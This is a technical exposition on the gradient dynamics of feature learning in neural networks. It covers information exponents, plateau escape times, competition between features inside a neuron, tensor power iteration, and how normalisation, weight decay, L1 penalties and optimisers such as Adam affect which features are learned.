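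Bruna and colleagues remove the logarithms for k ≥ 3 by accepting a fixed chance of failure. With a step of ε·d^(−k/2), the neuron reaches m = 0.5 within a constant times d^(k−1)/ε samples, and the probability of failure is at most proportional to ε. Halving the bound on the failure probability therefore doubles the bound on the number of samples.

The lower bound for k ≥ 3 applies only if the step size η is at most of order 1/√(nd), where n is the number of samples. For steps up to order 1/d, Ben Arous and colleagues rule out success only when there are fewer than about d^(k/2) samples. Larger steps, or training without the rescaling, might therefore shorten the plateau.

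*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* largely rules this out for ordinary SGD, which lets the length of w change freely. It proves that two-layer networks need about d^(k−1) samples for k ≥ 2, up to logarithms, even with steps as large as about d^(−1/2). For k = 4, such a step is d^(3/2) times the step size in the table. The proof covers the correlation loss, bounded targets and common activations such as ReLU.

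Without rescaling, noise keeps the overlap small by lengthening w. Each step adds a random multiple of an input to w. After n steps, the sum of these additions has length about η√(nd), but its component along v is only about η√n. The component is therefore about 1/√d of the length, the same ratio as at a random start.

These lower bounds apply to training that uses each example once and follows the plain gradient. Damian and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to about d^(k/2) by averaging the loss over nearby weight vectors, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* lists further reductions from using each example twice.

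### Constants for k = 2, and the effect of batches

For k = 2, the sample count is small enough that constants matter. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, calculate them for a teacher and a neuron that both use z², with label noise of variance Δ. Learning is possible only if η is below 2/((12 + Δ)d), and half of this limit is the best choice. A neuron that starts at m = 1/√d then reaches m = 0.5 after about

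(12 + Δ)/4 · d · ln(d/4)

examples. For d = 3,000 and noiseless labels, this is about 60,000 examples, or 20 per dimension. Label noise of variance 1 increases the number by only 8%, although the labels themselves have a variance of just 2.

Arnaboldi and colleagues compared this kind of calculation with simulated training in 3,000 dimensions. The noise scattered the individual runs but changed the escape time very little, so the averaged equation seems adequate for k = 2, as long as it includes the loss from rescaling. They also found that a wider network shortens the plateau only by a constant factor.

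Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the number of samples. Averaging the gradient over B examples divides the squared length of its noise by B, which permits a step B times as large. In their 2024 work on batch size, Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, increasing the batch keeps reducing the number of steps in this way up to about d^(k/2) examples. At that batch size, η is of order 1 and the neuron escapes after about d^(k/2−1) steps, up to logarithms, which is the same power of d as in T. A large batch can therefore remove the extra steps caused by noise, but the plateau of gradient flow remains.

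### Search and descent

Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a search phase, in which the overlap grows from about 1/√d to some fixed value such as 0.5, and a descent phase, in which it approaches 1. The search phase contains the whole plateau. It also accounts for all the differences in sample counts between growth orders, since the descent phase needs only order d samples for every k.

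The step-size limit explains why the descent takes so few samples. At m = 0.5, growth exceeds the loss from rescaling for any η below a constant divided by d, whatever the growth order. The remaining time under gradient flow doesn't depend on d. Bruna and colleagues therefore raise the step to order 1/d once the neuron has reached m = 0.5, and prove that order d further samples bring it as close to the target direction as desired. They point out that keeping the small step from the search phase would be slower. For k ≥ 3, the descent would then take about d^(k/2) samples. With k = 3 and d = 10,000, that is still only about a million samples, compared with about a hundred million for the search.

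With the largest usable step, noise along v adds up to about 1/√d over the whole search phase. This is as large as the starting overlap, so noise can change the escape time considerably. The same amount of noise is negligible next to an overlap of 0.5, so during the descent every run stays close to the path of the average gradient.

This explains why, in the simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues, runs from random starts took different paths while runs started at m = 0.5 stayed close together. The simulations used d = 3,000, with 300,000 examples for z² (about 12 times d log d) and 90 million for z³ − 3z (10 times d²).

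In a further experiment, neurons with activations z³, z² and z³ − 3z learned from the same 90 million inputs, from a random start. Their growth orders are 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and they escaped the plateau at very different times, with z³ − 3z by far the slowest. These runs confirm the ranking of the activations and the split between search and descent. Testing the exponents in d^(k−1) would require varying the dimension d, which was 3,000 throughout.

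## How features compete inside one neuron

The escape time describes a neuron with a single feature to learn. Most tasks have many features, but a neuron's weight vector can point in only one direction, so its overlaps with them cannot all become large. What the neuron learns depends largely on the growth order k. For k = 1 it learns a blend of features, and for k = 2 it aligns with the strongest one. For k ≥ 3 it can align with a weaker feature if that feature starts with a large enough lead in overlap.

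### The ratio law

Suppose that the teacher is a sum of terms a_i·h_k(v_i·x), where the target directions v_i are perpendicular to one another and the strengths a_i are positive. The neuron computes h_k(w·x) with w of length 1, and m_i is its overlap with v_i. The average correlation loss is then

L = −Σ a_i·m_i^k.

The downhill gradient is the sum of the vectors k·a_i·m_i^(k−1)·v_i, so each feature pushes the neuron only along its own direction. Subtracting the part along w, as before, gives

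dm_i/dt = k·a_i·m_i^(k−1) − k·R·m_i, with R = Σ a_j·m_j^k.

Dividing by m_i turns this into a relative growth rate, k·a_i·m_i^(k−2) − k·R. The normalisation term k·R is the same for every feature, so it cancels when we subtract one feature's rate from another's:

d/dt ln(m1/m2) = k·(a1·m1^(k−2) − a2·m2^(k−2)).

This ratio law is exact under gradient flow for overlaps of any size and any number of other features in the teacher. For even k, it applies to the absolute values of the overlaps. For odd k ≥ 3, only features with a positive starting overlap can win, because a negative overlap shrinks towards zero.

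### Order 1 blends features, order 2 selects the strongest

For k = 1, the right-hand side is a1/m1 − a2/m2. It is zero when m1/m2 = a1/a2, negative when the ratio is larger and positive when it is smaller, so the ratio moves towards a1/a2 wherever it starts. The neuron therefore ends as a mixture of the two features, weighted by strength. With strengths 2 and 1, the final overlaps are 0.89 and 0.45. This mixture is correct because the teacher is the linear function a1(v1·x) + a2(v2·x), which depends only on the component of x along a1v1 + a2v2.

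Blending is less welcome when the teacher has distinct nonlinear features. Take two features of strength 1, Gaussian inputs, and plain z³ in both teacher and neuron. Each feature then contributes a push of 18m² + 9, and the ratio law becomes

d/dt ln(m1/m2) = (m1 − m2)·(18 − 9/(m1·m2)).

The product m1·m2 cannot exceed 1/2 for a vector of length 1, so the last bracket is never positive and the ratio moves towards 1. The neuron ends halfway between the features, 45 degrees from each. Removing the linear part, which leaves z³ − 3z, makes the plateau far longer but lets the neuron settle on a single feature.

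For k = 2, the right-hand side of the ratio law is constant, 2(a1 − a2), so m1/m2 is multiplied by e^(2(a1−a2)t) over time t. The neuron eventually aligns with the stronger feature from any non-zero starting overlap, but this can take a long time. Suppose feature 1 has strength 1.1 and a starting overlap of 0.001, and feature 2 has strength 1 and a starting overlap of 0.01. At t = 5, the neuron's overlap with feature 2 is about 0.96. The two overlaps become equal only at t = 11.5, so a training run that stops early would leave the neuron close to the weaker feature.

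When k = 2, two equally strong features keep their starting ratio throughout training, so the neuron's final direction is a mixture set by the random start. No training method could identify v1 and v2 from this teacher's outputs, because (v1·x)² + (v2·x)² is the same function for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of v1 and v2. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) describes the same ambiguity for matrices with repeated eigenvalues.

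Higher degrees can resolve this ambiguity. Each Hermite degree in the activation adds its own term to the ratio law. When the features have equal strengths, the degree-2 terms cancel, and the next degree determines which feature the neuron learns. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2020) analyses such a case, where the teacher is a weighted sum of terms |v_i·x|. The activation |z| has information exponent 2, and training first fits the parts of the loss of degree 0 and 2. After a long plateau, the parts of degree 4 and above fall. Those parts have a unique solution, which lets the network recover the individual directions. The information exponent can therefore predict that a neuron will leave the equator quickly, but not how long it will take to settle on a feature.

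### From order 3, a head start can beat strength

For k ≥ 3, the ratio law compares the features by a score,

s_i = a_i·m_i^(k−2).

If feature 1 has the higher score, m1/m2 rises. That widens the gap in scores, which makes m1/m2 rise faster. The logarithm of s1/s2 grows at the rate k(k−2)(s1 − s2), so a lead in score never reverses, and the feature with the largest score at the start comes to dominate the neuron.

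The starting score s_i also determines the escape time from the previous section, which is 1/(k(k−2)·s_i). The winner is therefore the feature that would escape first if each feature were learned alone.

In one example with k = 4, two features of strength 1 have starting overlaps of 0.012 and 0.010. If each feature were alone, feature 1 would escape at t = 868 and feature 2 at t = 1,250.

| Time | m1 | m2 | m1/m2 |
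|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| 434 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 1.4 |
| 781 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 2.3 |
| 859 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 6.7 |

Feature 1 escapes at about t = 868, when m2 has reached only about 0.018. The ratio hardly changes for most of the time before the escape, and nearly all of the separation happens in the last tenth of that time.

While the normalisation term is negligible, the growth equation gives the loser's overlap at the moment of the winner's escape:

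m2(0)/(1 − s2/s1)^(1/(k−2)),

where s1 and s2 are the starting scores. In the example s2/s1 is 1/1.44, and the loser's overlap grows by a factor of only 1.8. If the scores had differed by 1%, the factor would have been 10, and the neuron would have briefly had a visible overlap with both features. After the escape, m1 is close to 1 and the ratio m1/m2 grows by a factor of about e⁴, or 55, per unit of time. Even a close contest then ends with a single feature.

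A feature's score is proportional to its strength and to its starting overlap raised to the power k − 2. For k = 4, a 20% larger starting overlap offsets a 44% advantage in strength, because 1.2² = 1.44. In the example, feature 2 would lose at strength 1.3, tie at 1.44 and win at 1.6. The same 20% difference in overlap offsets a 20% advantage in strength for k = 3 and a 107% advantage for k = 6, so chance matters more at higher orders.

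At a random start, the two overlaps behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the odds can be calculated. If one feature is twice as strong as the other, the neuron learns the weaker one 39% of the time for k = 4 and 45% for k = 6. For k = 3, the figure is 30% among starts where both overlaps are positive. A neuron is less likely to learn the strong feature when there are many weak ones, because one of them is likely to start with an unusually large overlap. For k = 4, if a feature of strength 2 competes with 100 features of strength 1, a given neuron learns the stronger feature only about 6% of the time.

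Allen-Zhu and Li use the same score for image patches to predict which of a class's two features a network learns. They measure a feature's strength by S, the sum of c^q over the patches that contain it, averaged over examples, where c is the feature's contrast in a patch. A feature belongs to what they call the "lottery winning" set if its largest starting overlap w·v with any of the class's neurons exceeds its rival's by a factor of (S_rival/S)^(1/(q−2)), plus a small margin. Because S depends on c^q, contrast matters more here than a does in the Gaussian model. With q = 4, doubling a feature's c multiplies the starting overlap its rival needs by 4, whereas doubling a in the Gaussian model with k = 4 multiplies it by only 1.4.

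### A comparison lemma for training in steps

The ratio law assumes gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. The push on a feature also contains the remaining error, which varies during training. Proofs about feature learning therefore rely on a discrete version of the law, the "tensor power method" lemma in the appendix of Allen-Zhu and Li. It compares two positive sequences, which stand for a neuron's overlaps with two features or for two neurons' overlaps with one feature:

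x(t+1) ≥ x(t) + η·C(t)·x(t)^(q−1),

y(t+1) ≤ y(t) + η·S·C(t)·y(t)^(q−1).

Here S is the strength of y relative to x. The lemma has these conditions:

- The power q is a constant of at least 3.
- The starting values x(0) and y(0) tend to zero as the problem grows.
- The common factor C(t) may vary, but it stays between two positive constants. S is also a positive constant.
- The start satisfies x(0) ≥ S^(1/(q−2))·y(0)·(1 + ε), where ε may be as small as one over a power of the logarithm of the number of classes.
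- The step size η is smaller than x(0) by logarithmic factors, a requirement that appears in the proof.

When x first reaches a given constant size, y is still at most y(0) times a power of that logarithm. This requires x to start with a higher score than y, by a small margin. The inequalities allow for noise and small effects from other parts of the data.

The proof measures time by the running total of η·C(t), which is the same for both sequences. It divides the growth of x into stages, each of which multiplies x by 1 + δ for a small δ. A stage that begins at level x takes about δ/x^(q−2) of this time. Later stages take less time, so the total over all stages is about 1/((q−2)·x(0)^(q−2)), almost regardless of the final level. The corresponding total for y is 1/((q−2)·S·y(0)^(q−2)), which is larger because y has the lower score. So y is still small when x reaches its final level. The limit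 on η keeps x from jumping far past the end of a stage in a single step.

This argument fails for q = 2, because every stage takes the same time. If S = 1 and x starts 20% ahead, y is still at about 83% of x when x becomes large. With q = 4, y would have grown to only 1.8 times its tiny starting value by then. If q = 2 and S is even slightly above 1, y eventually overtakes x whatever the head start. A small random lead can therefore decide the outcome only if q is at least 3. Allen-Zhu and Li define their smoothed ReLU for q ≥ 2 but state their results for q ≥ 3. This is a substantial assumption about the activation, and plain ReLU does not satisfy it because its slope is constant for positive z.

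Later papers have adapted the lemma to other settings. *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) treats the case q = 3, where the update is z + C·z² for constant C. It bounds the waiting time by 3/(C·z(0)) plus about eight steps per doubling, while the continuous equation gives 1/(C·z(0)). *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2022) adds a version with two different powers and uses it to bound how much a second kind of push accumulates while x grows. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) applies the comparison to convolutional networks.

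### Power iteration for tensors

The lemma is named after tensor power iteration, the algorithm that Montanari and Richard applied to their noisy tensor. The algorithm can also separate a tensor into several components, one for each feature. For k = 3, the tensor T has entries T_pqr = Σ a_i·v_i,p·v_i,q·v_i,r, where v_i,p is the p-th coordinate of v_i. Each step multiplies a unit vector u into two of the three indices, which gives the vector Σ a_i·m_i²·v_i with m_i = u·v_i, and then rescales this vector to length 1 to get the next u. With k indices, the vector before rescaling is Σ a_i·m_i^(k−1)·v_i.

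Apart from the constant factor k, this vector is the downhill gradient of the correlation loss. Gradient descent adds a small multiple of it to the old weights, whereas power iteration discards the old weights and keeps only the gradient. *Sharp Analysis of Power Iteration for Tensor PCA* (Wu and Zhou, 2024) describes power iteration as projected gradient ascent with an infinite step size. *Selective Multiple Power Iteration* (Ouerfelli, Tamaazousti and Rivasseau, 2021) rewrites it for k = 3 as gradient descent on the sphere with a finite step size that depends on the current vector. For a single feature of strength 1, that step size is 1/m³, which is a million at m = 0.01 and falls to 1 once the vector is aligned with the feature.

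The same score determines which feature wins. Each iteration changes m1/m2 to (a1/a2)·(m1/m2)^(k−1), which raises the score ratio s1/s2 to the power k − 1. In the example with equal strengths and k = 4, the overlap ratio grows from 1.2 to 1.7, then 5.2, then 137 in three iterations.

For k = 3, *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* proves that power iteration converges to the component with the largest initial score, |a_i·m_i|. After t iterations, the squared distance to that component is at most a constant times (second-largest initial score/largest initial score)^(2^(t+1)). For two equally strong components, one with an initial score 20% larger than the other, the bound is below 0.00002 after five iterations. Unlike gradient flow with k = 3, power iteration also works from a negative overlap, because one step squares the overlap and removes its sign.

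The paper also explains why a neuron can settle on a weak feature when k = 3 but not when k = 2. On the unit sphere, the isolated local maxima of Σ a_i·m_i³ are exactly the vectors v_i, so each feature attracts all sufficiently close starting points, however weak it is. For a matrix (k = 2), almost every start leads to an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Tensors also have other fixed points, such as the blends proportional to Σ v_i/a_i, where all the scores are equal, but a random start has probability zero of leading to one. To find the remaining components, the algorithm subtracts the component it has found from the tensor and starts again, which is called deflation.

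*A Tensor-EM Method for Large-Scale Latent Class Analysis with Binary Responses* (2021) notes that power iteration converges faster for a tensor with three indices than for a matrix. Higher orders still cause long plateaus in a neuron that takes small steps, because nothing rescales its updates. A push of size 0.0001 barely moves the neuron, whereas power iteration stretches the same push to length 1. Only the relative sizes of the components then matter, and higher powers separate those faster.

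Noise limits this advantage, since rescaling amplifies it too. Wu and Zhou return to Montanari and Richard's problem of a single hidden vector, with noise of variance 1 in every entry of the tensor. If the signal strength is d^((k−1)/2), the number of iterations needed grows only like log log d. For weaker signals, they approximate the progress towards the hidden vector by the recurrence

X(t+1) = γ·(X(t) + Z(t))^(k−1),

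where γ is the signal strength divided by d^((k−1)/2) and Z(t) is a fresh standard Gaussian number. If γ is small, X stays small and the noise effectively redraws the overlap at every iteration, until a draw happens to be large enough for the feedback to take over. The starting overlap then has little influence on when the iteration succeeds.

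## What the normalisation term does

A weight vector of fixed length can grow along one direction only by shrinking along others. The normalisation term, −k·R·m_i in the equation for several features, captures this trade-off. It stops the winner's growth at m = 1 and makes the losers shrink, but it doesn't affect which feature wins. Some other ways of restraining a neuron do affect which feature wins, because they don't reduce all components in the same proportion.

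### The same pull on every component

Besides its parts along the target directions, the neuron's weight vector has a remainder r that is perpendicular to all of them. The remainder has no growth term, but the normalisation term acts on it just as it acts on the overlaps. With k·R written out as a sum, the equations are

dm_i/dt = k·a_i·m_i^(k−1) − m_i·Σ_j k·a_j·m_j^k,

dr/dt = −r·Σ_j k·a_j·m_j^k.

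The sum is the same in every component's equation, so the normalisation term shrinks every component at the same percentage rate and cancels from the ratio law. It still makes all the overlaps smaller. For k ≥ 3, this slows the change in their ratios but cannot reverse it.

The pull matters from the start of training only if there are about as many features as dimensions. A feature grows only while its score, a_i·m_i^(k−2), exceeds R. With k = 4 and d equally strong features in d dimensions, R starts at about 3/d and a typical score is 1/d, so about 92% of the overlaps shrink from the first step. With 100 features in 10,000 dimensions, R starts at 3% of a typical score, so nearly all the overlaps grow at first.

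### Squared overlaps behave like competing species

The squares of the overlaps and the squared length of r add up to 1, so we can read them as shares of a whole. Writing p_i for m_i², the equation becomes

dp_i/dt = 2k·p_i·(f_i − Σ_j p_j·f_j), with f_i = a_i·m_i^(k−2).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, where p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i and f_i is that type's fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Here the selection score is the fitness, R is the average fitness, and the remainder r is a type with fitness zero. Ren and colleagues use the same equation for k = 4 but do not call it the replicator equation.

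The growth order k determines how a type's fitness depends on its share. For k = 1, fitness is a_i/m_i, which falls as a type becomes more common, so the neuron blends features. For k = 2, fitness is the constant a_i. For k ≥ 3, fitness rises with the type's share, so a common type can stop a rare one from spreading even if the rare one would be fitter at equal shares.

Gradient flow never increases the loss, and the average fitness R is minus the loss, so R never falls. For k ≥ 2, once a feature's score drops below R, the feature can never recover, because its score stays constant or shrinks while R rises. In the earlier example with k = 4 and starting overlaps of 0.012 and 0.010, the smaller overlap grows until the larger one reaches about 0.13, after which the smaller one shrinks.

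### Why a neuron can stay with a weak feature

Suppose that a neuron has settled on feature 1, so m_1 = 1, and a disturbance gives it a small overlap ε with feature 2. The equation for that overlap is

dε/dt ≈ k·a_2·ε^(k−1) − k·a_1·ε.

For k ≥ 3, the growth term contains a higher power of ε than the pull, so the pull is larger when ε is small enough. The disturbance then decays at a rate of about k·a_1. This holds for any positive a_1 and a_2, so every single-feature state is stable, even if the feature is the weakest in the teacher. For k = 2, the right-hand side is 2(a_2 − a_1)·ε, so only the state with the strongest feature is stable.

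The scores determine how large a disturbance must be to make the neuron switch features. If feature 2 is 100 times as strong as feature 1, the neuron switches from feature 1 to feature 2 when a disturbance turns it more than 5.7 degrees towards feature 2 for k = 4, or 0.57 degrees for k = 3. Random disturbances rarely turn it this far towards feature 2 in high dimensions. A random turn of 30 degrees in 10,000 dimensions typically creates an overlap of only 0.005 with any given direction, which is far too small to cause a switch for k = 4.

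A similar contrast appears in a model with different data. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studies networks that learn group operations, such as addition modulo a number. During one stage of training, each neuron climbs its own "energy" function, and Tian fixes the length of the neuron's weight vector at 1 as a stand-in for weight decay. With a linear activation, the energy is quadratic in the weights and has a single maximum, as for k = 2. With z², the energy has degree 4, and Tian proves that it has many separate local maxima and that each one corresponds to one feature.

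### When the length is free

Most networks don't fix the lengths of their weight vectors. The table compares the equations for the component w_i = w·v_i under four kinds of restraint. The last column gives the pull divided by the component. A restraint preserves the ratios between components only if this quotient is the same for all of them.

| Restraint | Growth minus pull | Pull relative to w_i |
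|---|---|---|
| Fixed length 1 | k·a_i·w_i^(k−1) − k·R·w_i | k·R, the same for all |
| None | k·a_i·w_i^(k−1) | 0 |
| Weight decay λ | k·a_i·w_i^(k−1) − λ·w_i | λ, the same for all |
| L1 penalty λ | k·a_i·w_i^(k−1) − λ·sign(w_i) | λ/\|w_i\|, larger for small components |

With no restraint at all, let ρ be the length of w, so that w_i = ρ·m_i. The gradient then lengthens w at the rate dρ/dt = k·ρ^(k−1)·R. Differentiating m_i = w_i/ρ gives

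dm_i/dt = ρ^(k−2)·(k·a_i·m_i^(k−1) − k·R·m_i).

The bracketed expression is the right-hand side of the equation on the unit sphere, so the direction of w follows the same path as before. The length of w affects only how fast the direction moves along that path. The normalisation term appears even though the length is not fixed, because an overlap is a cosine, and its definition divides by the length.

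For k > 2, short weight vectors turn slowly. The plateau at length ρ = 0.1 is 10 times as long as at ρ = 1 for k = 3, and 100 times as long for k = 4. For k = 2, the vector's length does not affect the plateau. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) proves a matching result for a two-layer network with activation max(0, z)^q and q ≥ 3. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ0, gradient descent takes time of order σ0^(−(q−2)) to learn the feature, up to logarithmic factors.

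Normalisation does, however, shrink the other components towards zero. If the weight vector's length is free, they keep their initial values and only their share of the vector falls, so a visible part of the random start remains in the weights if training ends before the winning component has become very large.

Something must still stop the growth of the winner. In the squared loss, the neuron's own output does this. Ren and colleagues' student neuron applies its activation to the direction of w alone and multiplies the result by ρ². For one such neuron with activation h_k, the average loss is a constant plus

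−ρ²·R + ρ⁴/2.

The term ρ⁴/2 comes from the square of the neuron's output. It doesn't depend on the weight vector's direction, so the overlaps obey the equation on the sphere at a speed that no longer depends on ρ. The length obeys dρ/dt = 2ρ·(R − ρ²) and settles at ρ² = a, where the neuron's output matches the feature's contribution to the label. On the plateau, R is tiny and the length hardly changes. For k = 4, a short weight vector has grown only about 7% longer by the time its overlap reaches 0.5. It then grows exponentially, and for a = 1 it takes only about 7 time units to approach its final length, even from a length of one millionth. The preceding plateau lasts 1,250 time units if the neuron starts at m = 0.01.

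### Weight decay sets a survival threshold

Weight decay subtracts λ·w from the update. On the sphere this has no effect, because the correction for length removes everything that points along w. With a free length, a component w_i grows only if its growth term exceeds λ·w_i, so for k ≥ 3 it must start above

(λ/(k·a_i))^(1/(k−2)).

For k = 4, a = 1 and λ = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.016. A neuron of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions typically starts at 0.01, and about 11% of neurons start above the threshold. If there is only one feature to learn, the other 89% shrink to zero.

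This threshold may seem to contradict the claim that a proportional pull does not affect selection. But weight decay acts on the direction only by shortening w, and a shorter vector turns more slowly. Substituting w_i = e^(−λt)·y_i removes the decay term from the equation and multiplies the growth term by e^(−λ(k−2)t). The direction therefore follows the same path as without weight decay, on a clock that slows down and never passes

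1/(λ·(k−2)).

In the example this limit is 500 time units. Without weight decay, a neuron that starts at 0.016 would escape at about that time, and one that starts at 0.01 would take 1,250 time units. With weight decay, the second neuron's direction stops changing partway through the plateau. Weight decay thus determines whether a neuron finishes turning towards the feature determined by the scores.

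The threshold can still keep a whole network from learning weak features. With 100 features of strength 1, almost every neuron has at least one overlap above the threshold of 0.016, so almost every neuron survives. But the threshold for a feature of strength 0.1 is 0.05, and only about one neuron in 1.7 million starts with an overlap above that.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, prove a version of this threshold for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, again using the activation max(0, z)^q with q ≥ 3. If λ is well above σ0^(q−2), training stays stuck at the initialisation. The formula above gives the same order of magnitude, since each component starts at about σ0. For AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient, they find that values of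 λ up to order 1 still work. This makes sense because AdamW moves a weight by about η per step however small its gradient is, so a small start is no longer a disadvantage.

In experiments with the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Adam's test error rose sharply for λ above 0.05, while AdamW tolerated 0.5. These results support the difference between the optimisers but provide little evidence about the exponent q − 2, since testing that would require varying σ0 in a network with power activations.

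Zou and colleagues prove that, for both gradient descent and Adam, weight decay that takes effect late in training limits the final size of the weights but preserves the pattern they learned early, whether that pattern is the feature or noise.

### An L1 penalty favours the largest weight

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. It shrinks every non-zero weight by the same amount per unit of time, which is a larger percentage of a small weight than of a large one. It can therefore create a winner-take-all contest where the growth term alone would not.

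A small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, shows how. It has n features and N neurons, and W_ic is the weight between feature i and neuron c. The same weights encode the input and decode it again, with a ReLU at the output. While features do not interfere with one another, and with constant factors dropped, gradient flow gives

d|W_ic|/dt = (1 − |W_i|²)·|W_ic| − λ,

where |W_i| is the length of feature i's list of weights. The growth term is proportional to the weight, as for k = 2 with equal strengths, so without the penalty all the ratios would stay at their starting values. With the penalty, weights above λ/(1 − |W_i|²) grow and those below it shrink. As |W_i| approaches 1 this threshold rises, and it eliminates one weight after another until a single neuron represents the feature. The process takes a time of order 1/λ, and the neuron with the largest initial weight usually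 wins.

Here the limit on length applies to each feature's weights across neurons, so neurons compete for a feature, rather than features competing for a neuron as they do on the unit sphere. Nothing limits how many features one neuron can learn, so a neuron may end up with two unrelated features by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This is called incidental polysemanticity.

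Roughly n²/(4N) neurons should end up shared by two features, or 64 for n = N = 256 and 4 for N = 4,096. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has its largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/N. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and only the one with the larger weight stays. If the signs differ, as they do for about half the pairs, the ReLU cuts off the interference and both features stay. Simulations over this range of N fit the estimate well. But the training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so a shared neuron never caused an error. If the two features often appeared together, sharing would cause errors, and there would probably be fewer shared neurons.

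### Uneven inputs and normalised outputs

So far the squared loss has restrained only the neuron's length, because the inputs have had the same variance in every direction and the average of σ(w·x)² has therefore been the same for all unit vectors w. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when the variances differ, using Gaussian inputs whose variance along one direction is 1 + κ times the variance along the others.

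Even when the special direction is the target direction v itself, so that the inputs alone reveal v, the overlap can stay at order 1/√d forever for a ReLU neuron on the unit sphere and information exponents k above 2. This can happen even under gradient flow with unlimited data. The proof covers κ between a constant and a multiple of d^((k−2)/(k−1)), and the result holds with probability at least 0.99 over the random start. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, that power of d is about 460.

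The average squared output of a ReLU neuron is half the variance of w·x, so it rises as the neuron turns towards v. While the overlap is small, the output has almost no correlation with the label and only adds to the error. The squared loss therefore pushes the neuron back to the equator. Near a random start, the overlap changes at a rate of roughly

C·(√κ·m)^(k−1) − m/2

for some constant C. This has the same shape as the equation with weight decay, and it also has a threshold. With C = 1, k = 4 and κ = 100, the overlap must start above about 0.022, more than twice its typical value in 10,000 dimensions. Unlike weight decay, though, this pull acts on the component along v in particular, so it does change the neuron's direction.

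Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues remove the pull by dividing w·x by its standard deviation before applying the activation. The average squared output is then the same for every w. The division resembles batch normalisation, a standard layer that subtracts the mean of a neuron's values over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Once w·x is divided by its standard deviation, gradient flow recovers v from a positive starting overlap if the Hermite coefficients of teacher and neuron have suitable signs. The time needed depends on the starting overlap in the same way as for inputs with equal variance. Overlap here means the overlap after rescaling the inputs to equal variance in all directions.

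Normalising a neuron's final output has a different effect. *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* analyses networks trained without labels to give matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Each image contains either a strong or a weak feature, and the activation is z³. Batch normalisation of the outputs prevents the network from giving the same output for every image. But the paper proves that every neuron still learns the strong feature, so normalisation does not make the neurons diverse.

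The result changes when one of the two branches has a trainable "prediction head", a matrix that mixes the outputs of different neurons. Once neuron 1 has learned the strong feature, the head adds some of neuron 1's output to neuron 2's. If both features have variance 1 and the mixed output contains amounts c_1 of the strong feature and c_2 of the weak one, normalisation turns c_2 into c_2/√(c_1² + c_2²), which rises with c_2 at a rate proportional to c_1². The corresponding rate for c_1 is proportional to c_2². With c_1 = 1 and c_2 = 0.1, training is thus 100 times as sensitive to the weak feature as to the strong one. More of the strong feature would mostly increase the standard deviation by which the output is divided.

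This lets neuron 2 learn the weak feature. The proof also requires that no gradient flows through the other branch, which has no head and so lacks the borrowed feature. According to the paper, without the output normalisation the strong feature would dominate even with a trainable head. The theory predicts that the head's mixing weights rise and later return to zero. In experiments on three image data sets, they usually rose and fell, but returned to zero in only some runs.

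### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

Dividing the gradient by its length can remove the long plateau, which comes from tiny gradients. On the unit sphere with a single feature, this gives dm/dt = √(1 − m²), so the angle between w and v shrinks at a constant speed and the neuron aligns with v in at most π/2 time units for any k. With several features, the division scales all components of the gradient by the same factor. The neuron therefore follows the same path in less time and still learns the feature with the highest starting score. This doesn't work with one example per step, because the gradient is then mostly noise.

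Adam can change which feature wins because it rescales each coordinate separately. With small steps, it behaves much like sign descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount η in the direction that lowers the loss. If each feature lies along its own coordinate axis, all the components grow at the same speed. A feature's strength and head start no longer matter, so the neuron learns a blend, as it does for k = 1. If the features are spread over many coordinates, the outcome depends on how they overlap with the axes.

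Zou and colleagues built a data set in which this difference determines whether the network learns the feature or the noise. Each example has one patch containing the feature, in a single coordinate, and one patch of noise spread over s coordinates. Under gradient descent, the overlap with each patch grows at a rate proportional to its own (q−1)th power. The network learns the feature because it appears in every example, while each noise patch appears in only one. Under sign descent, the overlap with the feature rises by η per step, but the overlap with a noise patch gains from all s coordinates at once. In their simulation, with s = 100 and a noise level of 0.1 per coordinate, the noise overlap grows about eight times as fast as the feature overlap.

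Both methods fitted all 200 training examples in that simulation, but the test error was 0 for gradient descent and 88% for Adam. Adam did worse than guessing because the noise patches also contained a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign, which the network learned along with the noise. Zou and colleagues call this data distribution an extreme case. Tang and colleagues add that the failure depends on batch size. They prove that Adam learns the feature when batches are small, because a given noise patch then rarely appears in a batch, while the feature always does. They also point out that some modern vision networks train well with large batches, contrary to their theory.

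Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It decomposes the gradient matrix into its singular directions and sets all the non-zero singular values to 1. For a single neuron, the gradient matrix has one row, and its only singular value is the length of the gradient. Muon without momentum is then gradient descent with a normalised gradient, and it leaves the winner unchanged. Any effect on selection must come from how Muon couples the updates of several neurons.

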